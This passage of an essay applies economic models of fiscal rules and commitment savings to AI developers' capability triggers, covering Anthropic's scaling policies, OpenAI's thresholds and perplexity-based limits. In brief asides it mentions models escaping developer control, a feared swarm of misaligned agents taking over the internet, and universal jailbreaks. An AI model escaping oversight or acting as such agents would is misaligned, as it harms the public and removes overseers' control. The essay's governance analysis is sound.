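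Some of the penalties come from financial markets. In the European Union, governments that broke the rules paid interest rates 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points further above the benchmark, on average, than governments that complied. This comparison probably overstates the penalty, because governments in financial trouble are more likely to break the rules and would pay higher rates anyway.

Official penalties are not always imposed. France and Germany ran deficits above the European limit in 2003 and faced no sanctions, as Halac and Yared (2017) note in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Self-Enforcement*. A penalty that also hurts those who impose it is unattractive once the breach has happened, and other members had to consider how punishing two of Europe's largest economies would affect their own. A government that regarded its leading AI developer as a national asset would face the same difficulty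 in penalizing it.

### When the only penalty is what happens next

A limit can survive even when no outsider can impose a penalty, if breaking it makes future decision-makers behave worse. *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Halac and Yared, 2025) studies a series of governments that each overvalue spending during their own term. Each government agrees with society about what its successors should do, so it is worse off if they stop being careful.

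The best arrangement that such governments can sustain by themselves has two regimes. In the responsible regime, governments observe a limit on borrowing. A government with a great enough need may break the limit, and the country then enters an irresponsible regime, in which governments borrow even more than their own bias would lead them to. The country returns to the responsible regime once a government has borrowed enough, which tends to happen in a crisis.

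Including a promise of reform makes the punishment harsher, because governments borrow extra to bring the reform about. A government that is only just willing to make this trade gives too little weight to the cost of the extra borrowing, so society loses by it. The irresponsible regime is therefore a stronger deterrent than letting every future government do as it likes, and it is always temporary.

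Halac and Yared connect this to budget reform in the United States and Europe between 1980 and 2014, when periods of austerity tended to begin and end around recessions. Several countries adopted reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, and governments abandoned most of them after the 2020 recession. The theory fits this history, but simpler explanations might too, such as voters losing patience with austerity.

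The threat also has to be credible. In a version of the model with logarithmic utility, it works only if governments are patient enough and biased enough toward overspending. The bias is necessary because the threatened punishment is a period of overspending. An unbiased government would make the right choice after a breach, so the threat would not deter its predecessor.

In the capability model, a simpler threat is that once a company breaks its ceiling, its managers choose freely for every later AI model. Suppose each AI model brings fresh evidence. The loss from giving up a ceiling of 28.9 is then 0.038 per AI model, which adds up to 0.28, the penalty needed to enforce that ceiling, only if today's managers care about at least the next eight. A ceiling of 38.8 requires them to look a little more than four AI models ahead. If they look fewer than about two and a half ahead, they cannot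 sustain any ceiling that would restrain them.

The mechanism could work for a company whose managers are impatient but share the rule-writer's long-term aims. They might obey a trigger because ignoring it once would make it easier for their successors to ignore it. Something like this happened in Chile, where the government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration kept ignoring it. A company can also withdraw a promise before it has to break it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The only penalty then is damage to the credibility of its next promise.

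The threat of losing the limit does not deter a developer whose bias comes from harm that falls on other people. Such a developer also wants a loose ceiling for its future models, so losing the limit is a reward. In that case, outsiders have to impose the penalty.

Even when the threat of a period of reckless development would work, it is a bad one to rely on for AI. A government that overspends for a few years can usually repair the damage, but reckless AI development might pass the danger point, and a later return to caution might not undo the harm. Since the best rule sometimes involves carrying out the threat, a rule-writer should want penalties that take away the developer's money or access to chips and don't make a catastrophe more likely.

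### People who choose their own penalties

Savings accounts provide better experimental evidence than fiscal rules, because researchers can assign the terms at random. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a bank in the Philippines and offered 710 randomly selected clients an account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of those 710, 202 (28%) accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group.

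The result shows that some people want to bind themselves and can save more by doing so. But the bank enforced the restriction, so the account was closer to Amador and colleagues' fully enforced minimum than to a promise. Most people turned the account down, although we can't tell how many had no need for it and how many underestimated their bias.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Which early withdrawal penalty attracts the most deposits to a commitment savings account?*, tested how strict people want a commitment account to be. They gave American participants money to divide between an account with free withdrawals and a commitment account. They randomly assigned whether the commitment account charged 10% for early withdrawals, charged 20%, or did not allow them. When both accounts paid the same interest, stricter terms attracted more money. The commitment account's share rose from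 roughly two-fifths with the 10% penalty to more than half when early withdrawals were not allowed.

Somebody without present bias would have no reason to prefer the stricter account at the same interest rate, so the pattern suggests that some participants knew about their bias and expected a small penalty to be too weak. Strictness made less difference when the commitment account paid more interest than the other account. Beshears and colleagues took this as a sign that the sample also included people who had no bias, or didn't know they had it, and used the commitment account for the interest.

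Commitments can fail when people choose the penalty themselves. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John described a field experiment in the Philippines in which low-income clients chose a regular deposit plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Of those who signed up, 55% defaulted and paid the penalty. John argues that many clients knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, so they chose penalties too small to keep them saving.

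These clients were like a developer with a ceiling of 28.9 and a penalty of only 0.1, who may end up worse off than with no rule. AI companies that write their own policies also choose both the limit and the consequences of breaking it. A company is likely to choose consequences that are too mild if it underestimates how tempted it will be, or if it wants a policy mainly for appearances. An outsider who sees only the policy would have trouble telling which reason applies.

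All these experiments involve individuals and fairly small sums, so we can't infer much from them about how often companies would keep promises worth billions of dollars. They do show that a decider's willingness to accept a rule is a poor guide to whether the penalty is large enough.

### Several rule-writers at once

A rule-writer may also have to consider what other rule-writers are doing. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy* (Halac and Yared, 2015) compares limits that countries set separately with limits they set together. In its model, the countries start out identical, each later learns its own need to spend, and they can borrow only from one another. The model assumes that every limit can be fully enforced.

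The countries affect each other through the interest rate. If all of them loosen their limits, they try to borrow more and the interest rate rises. A single country is too small to affect the rate, so it ignores this when setting its own limit. A joint authority takes the change in the rate into account, which introduces two opposing effects.

Tighter limits everywhere lower the interest rate, which helps the countries that most need to borrow, even if governments have no bias. But a low rate also makes borrowing more attractive to governments that already borrow too much, so looser limits can improve discipline by making debt more expensive.

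The joint limit is tighter than the separate ones when the bias is small, because the help to needy borrowers matters more, and looser when the bias is large, because discipline matters more. In some cases with a very large bias, all the countries would be better off abolishing their limits together than keeping the ones they would choose separately. Those separate limits would stop every country from borrowing, while without limits a high interest rate would restrain borrowing and still leave room to respond to need.

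When the bias is large, a country that adds a stricter limit of its own makes things harder for the others, because its reduced borrowing lowers the interest rate and tempts them to borrow more. Germany adopted a similar limit, a constitutional debt brake tighter than the European rules. Halac and Yared find that the joint authority should respond by tightening the limits for every country.

We can't conclude from the model that AI developers with a strong bias should agree on looser limits than they would choose alone. In the model, one government's debt affects the others only through the interest rate, and Halac and Yared say their results may change if debt also does harm in other ways, such as by spreading a crisis. AI developers don't lend capability to each other at a price that rises when they all want more. One developer's progress pressures its rivals to speed up, and a catastrophe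 caused by one could harm everyone.

The closest equivalent to the interest rate might be the price of computing power. If several developers held back and the supply of chips stayed the same, chips would get cheaper and the other developers could buy more. Restraint by some would then encourage others to go too far, as it does among the countries. But chipmakers can adjust production, and nothing suggests that a high chip price would keep a well-funded developer below the danger point.

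Shared harm is a more direct reason for joint limits, and it favors tighter limits whether the bias is large or small. Suppose a company writes its own rule and counts only half the harm from a catastrophe. In the capability model, halving the loss doubles the ceiling, so the company would set it at 57.7. A joint authority that counted all the harm would set it at 28.9. The joint ceiling would also need a larger penalty, because every company would consider it too strict from the beginning.

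## How AI developers have written and rewritten their triggers

A company that sets its own limit can change it before it restricts what the company does. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first AI developers to publish such limits, in September and December 2023 respectively, and both have since rewritten them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) called the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment and said in the same sentence that the framework would change over time. The policy addressed the risk of catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level.

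In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic said that perhaps its most notable promise was to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both if it became able to build more capable models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. In its 2023 announcement, the company presented this promise as an incentive as well as a restraint, because solving the safety problems would allow scaling to resume.

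Anthropic did not know at what point models would become dangerous, so it built a buffer into its testing. It planned to test for the next safety level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while the dangerous capability was still about a sixfold increase away, so that a model would not reach it between tests. But the buffer was measured in compute, and Anthropic had to guess how much capability a sixfold increase would add.

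When Anthropic adopted its rule, it had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards, but it promised to do so before it reached ASL-3. It warned that some of them might depend on research problems nobody had solved. The company therefore left part of the rule to be written later, by people who would be more tempted to make it lenient.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the company's earlier promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. It also widened an exception that the 2023 version had limited to extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

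Anthropic next changed the safeguards and left the trigger as it was. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective May 14 of that year, opened with the same commitment but made the ASL-3 security standard narrower and easier to meet. The company no longer had to protect a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, against employees who already had access to the systems that process them. Eight days after the policy took effect, Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3.

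### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version 3.0. In its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research center GovAI describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

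The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with some outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix sets out commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that two years of experience had shown the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The capability thresholds were more ambiguous than expected, because models came close to them and tests could not settle whether they had crossed them. Governments had acted slowly, and the security requirements at the highest levels were hard for a single company to meet. Anthropic also argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

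Only the point about ambiguous thresholds concerns evidence of danger, and it doesn't obviously favor a looser rule. If tests cannot locate the danger point, a rule-writer could widen the buffer, as the original policy did on a small scale. The other reasons, which concern competition and politics, may be good ones, but they would apply just as much if the danger point were close.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the if-then idea, thinks that political will to slow AI down has fallen well short of what he and others hoped, and that some of the founding hopes for these policies now look untenable. He thinks this lack of will is even worse news for people who want an immediate pause. He also thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been a worse choice than one at the point the original policy implied, because it would have prevented a great deal of useful safety research and reduced catastrophic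 risk hardly at all.

Some critics say if-then commitments absorbed talent and attention that could have gone into measures that slow development directly, such as legal liability or a moratorium on new data centers. They also say nobody has worked out how to connect a capability test to a law. Karnofsky replies that California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice already contain significant elements of the if-then approach, while deliberate attempts to slow AI have made no progress.

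Anthropic has kept revising its policy. In the notes to version 3.1, dated April 2, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. A developer that sets a ceiling is always free to pause before reaching it. In 2023 Anthropic had given up the freedom to continue past a ceiling, and the clarification did not restore that commitment. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has the same main sections and still includes the appendix on competitors.

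### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also requires them during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, it is supposed to halt development until it has.

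A model reaches Critical for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces improvements equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

One objection is that both conditions would be met too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before the second condition was met. The first requires a model that already does research better than the best humans, and by then it may be hard to stop whatever the model has started. Anthropic set its comparable threshold at a doubling of the pace. In November, METR found that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, which is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's.

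The conditions are also hard to measure. OpenAI gave no rule for deciding when one release is a generation ahead of another. Even for pretraining, the first and best-measured stage of training, Epoch AI's estimate of how long algorithms take to double in efficiency ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a factor of three. Much recent progress has come from later stages, which researchers measure less well. A company could therefore go well past a fivefold acceleration and still be able to dispute that it had.

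One proposed replacement is to halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches two months, with an independent body judging whether it has. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Two months is roughly what a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading conference. The figure is arbitrary, as its supporters admit, but it would at least be chosen in advance. However, METR considers its current tests unreliable above 16 hours, and two months of work is more than 300 hours, so the trigger would depend on a test that doesn't exist yet.

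OpenAI also has an exception that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Whether such an exception makes sense depends on how the risks combine. If the danger comes from a capability existing anywhere in the world, a rival that has released it has already done most of the harm, and a careful developer adds little more by following. But if each model is a separate danger, because thieves could steal it or it could escape its developer's control, two models that each carry a 1% risk carry a combined risk of almost 2%. OpenAI decides for itself which of these situations it is in. The condition that it must stay more protective than its rival is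 also easy to meet if the rival has weak safeguards.

### When the developer cannot rule it out

Developers expected tests to show whether a model had a dangerous capability. Several times since 2025, the tests have not ruled it out, and the developer has treated the trigger as reached.

The first case was Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could rule out the ASL-3 capability for every earlier model, but could not clearly do so for this one, whose knowledge of biological and chemical weapons had improved. It therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards without concluding that the model had passed the threshold. According to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), these included protection against theft of the weights and against universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on almost any request.

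In July 2025, OpenAI also applied its safeguards for High capability as a precaution, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defined High as the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this.

The most serious case so far is GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on August 7, 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On September 1 it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but restricted the most powerful cyber tools to a small group.

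The burden of proof can affect where a developer stops as much as the stated level of the trigger does. Suppose the trigger in the capability model is at 28.9, the best ceiling for a β of 0.69, but tests measure capability only to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the developer must stop only when tests prove that a model is past the trigger, it typically stops at about 43. If it must stop unless tests prove that the model is below the trigger, it typically stops at about 19.

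| Who has to prove their case | Effective ceiling | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because tests are exact | 28.9 | 0.039 |
| Whoever says the model is dangerous | about 43 | 0.061 |
| Whoever says the model is safe | about 19 | 0.074 |
| No rule | none | 0.076 |

Requiring proof of safety does badly here because 28.9 was already the right place to stop, and allowing for test error adds a second layer of caution. Anyone who plans to require proof of safety should therefore set a higher trigger. If the written trigger is too high, as critics say OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is, requiring proof of safety brings the level at which development actually stops closer to the right one.

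The burden of proof also affects how much effort a developer puts into testing. A developer has little reason to improve its tests when somebody has to prove danger, because poor tests let it go further. It has more reason to improve them when it has to prove safety, since better tests then let it go further.

But in all three cases the developer made the judgment itself and could still release the model with safeguards. In effect, the limit applied only to capability without safeguards. A company loses relatively little by saying that it cannot rule out a danger if it has the safeguards ready. It would lose far more if saying so meant abandoning the model, and it might then interpret the test results as more reassuring. OpenAI's pauses in August show that such an admission can still cause some setback, though Astra reached customers within a month.

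Newman and colleagues argue that private companies shouldn't decide alone what is safe enough, and that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds. They also point to Google, which reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. An early-warning threshold is a separate trigger set lower than the main one, so the developer can start to prepare before deciding whether the dangerous capability is present.

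### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a trigger that does not depend on tests for particular dangers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. He published OpenAI's own scores to start the process, even though this lets competitors see where the company stands.

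A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

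The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities appear. The third column converts them to perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
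| later models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| an upgraded model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| models to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | unknown |

Pachocki expects more abilities to appear in the last range, but said that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI-driven research could set off rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behavior. His example of a milestone is a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning.

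The proposal avoids some problems with OpenAI's older threshold. Anyone with the model and the text can recalculate a perplexity score, and the score does not require a theory of which danger comes next. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who considers perplexity a natural metric to set limits on. A colleague of hers at METR, speaking personally, thought this was better than limiting computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

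The biggest weakness of perplexity as a ceiling is that it measures only pretraining. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. A perplexity limit set just past GPT-4 would have allowed all of that progress.

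Mint's *Explained* lists this among four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Another is that developers use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Scores also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1, and the one that splits it into 900 longer tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.11. OpenAI changed how it splits text with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. Measuring the loss per character would remove this problem, but not the differences in data.

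Perplexity also has a floor, because no model could predict human writing perfectly, but nobody knows where it is. Suppose a model's score improves from 0.70 to 0.68. If the floor is 0.30, the model has removed 5% of the avoidable error, and if the floor is 0.60, it has removed 20%. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring large leaps in ability, so equal steps may become more dangerous as the score falls. The rule-writer would need smaller steps near the floor but wouldn't know where to begin them.

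The last of the four weaknesses is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki granted that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the AI companies, made the same point more sharply. A rule-writer can express a capability limit as a perplexity score, but can't tell from perplexity alone which score marks the danger point.

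According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind said a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits it held back only a small amount of text for the measurement.

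A developer under a perplexity limit would also want its score to look worse than it was. The easiest way to do that is to test the model on text that is hard to predict, so someone else would have to choose the text.

### Evolving limits without a number

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into two principles. They wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI proposed that passing the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

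This is a sensible structure for a limit that moves with the evidence, because a developer can't produce a better way of monitoring models just by wanting one, provided that somebody defines "better" before the developer reaches the limit. But OpenAI has not yet specified what would make the limit binding. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

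OpenAI wants shared limits because of competition. It says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies were following comparable standards. A common limit would reduce that disadvantage, so a company that sincerely wanted to be careful would ask for one, but so would a company that preferred to wait for an agreement before accepting any limit.

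Some researchers have suggested numerical thresholds. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers thresholds for risk to society ranging from 0.01% to 0.00000001% per year. It tentatively recommends that companies choose their ASL-4 threshold from that range and set their ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. The figures refer to the risk before any safeguards. Even the highest is a hundredth of the 1% in the capability model. The range covers a factor of a million, so a company could accept the method and still have a wide choice of ceilings.

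### Speed limits and the six-week delay

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, which he said did not mean an end to training. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined harm on that scale as catastrophic.

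The law that Amodei proposed in his November essay would include audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit is the waiting period discussed earlier, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That promise sets no fixed limit on capability, because it depends entirely on what the person deciding believes at the time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks why Amodei expects that he would notice if safety became impossible and would then stop.

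Anthropic also announced with the essay that it would postpone pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. The Straits Times reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic could extend it in January.

Outsiders have almost no way to check this delay, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. The post also notes that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, in the filing for its stock market listing, which described the delay as a risk to its revenue and competitive position.

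That filing is mild evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. Such filings could also make it slightly legally riskier for a listed company to break its promises, although securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, not for building a dangerous model.

The delay differs from the 2023 pause commitment because Anthropic chose it already knowing what it would give up and what its competitors were doing. A developer can always choose caution in this way, and sometimes will, but the 2023 commitment covered the cases in which Anthropic would prefer not to pause.

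### The triggers compared

A company that breaches most of these arrangements mainly risks its reputation. SB 53 allows California to fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation if it departs from the safety framework it publishes under the law. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaching the policy would not necessarily lead to a fine. A $1 million fine would also be negligible for a company of Anthropic's size.

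| Arrangement | What the trigger is written on | Who judges | What a breach costs | Who can move the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | tests for the next safety level, with a buffer | Anthropic | reputation | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | the company's assessment of risk and of its lead over rivals | Anthropic, with some outside review | reputation | Anthropic |
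| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | High and Critical capabilities | OpenAI | reputation, perhaps a small fine | OpenAI, including when a rival drops its safeguards |
| OpenAI's evolving limits (proposed) | perplexity and other tests, with no number yet | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | time since training a frontier model | Anthropic | reputation | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | the company's satisfaction with its security and alignment | Anthropic | reputation | Anthropic |
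| Amodei's waiting period (proposed) | 60 to 90 days after training | undecided | depends on the law | a qualified agency |

In every arrangement already in force, the company that judges whether it has reached the limit can also change the limit. In the economic models, whoever writes the rule can remove options from whoever decides later. These companies have made some options embarrassing for their future decision-makers to choose, but they haven't removed any.

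### What each side says

People who want rigid triggers usually start from the fact that nobody knows what level of AI capability is dangerous. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says the driver has to stop, not just slow down. He thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 km/h. If six more generations of models would take us to the point of no return, the waits would add up to 84 days.

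Häggström disagrees with Amodei largely because he assumes that nothing useful happens in those 84 days. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster isn't fixed but depends on how developers build the technology, so extra time lets them reduce it. If he is right, slowing down makes disaster less likely as well as delaying it, but if safety work doesn't keep up, the same disaster happens a little later. Pachocki expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to match the full potential acceleration in pretraining.

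They also disagree about whether a company should act alone. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Since February, Anthropic has argued that a company that pauses alone gives the lead to less careful developers. Others who favor firm limits accept that stopping today is politically unrealistic. They want governments or independent bodies to set a red line beyond current capabilities, which companies may find easier to accept before they reach it.

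Those who prefer revisable triggers say the first versions were bound to contain mistakes. Anthropic calls its policy a living document and expects to keep changing it as it learns how the policy works in practice. OpenAI wants limits to change as confidence in safety methods grows. A company held to its 2023 rules would be using tests and safety levels it wrote before seeing any of the models they were meant for.

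Advocates of commitment and advocates of flexibility can both cite this history. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it had more than two years of new evidence about how thresholds work, was in a close race with OpenAI, and had good commercial reasons to continue. New evidence, competition and present bias could each explain the change, and we cannot tell which of them did from the published versions of the policy alone.

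The timing of a revision also doesn't show whether the company was biased. A biased company would loosen its limit as it got close to it, but that is also when an unbiased company learns most about whether the limit was in the right place. The narrower security standard of May 2025 came eight days before the release that depended on it, which fits both explanations. An outsider could begin to tell which is right only if the company had written down beforehand what evidence would persuade it to change the rule.
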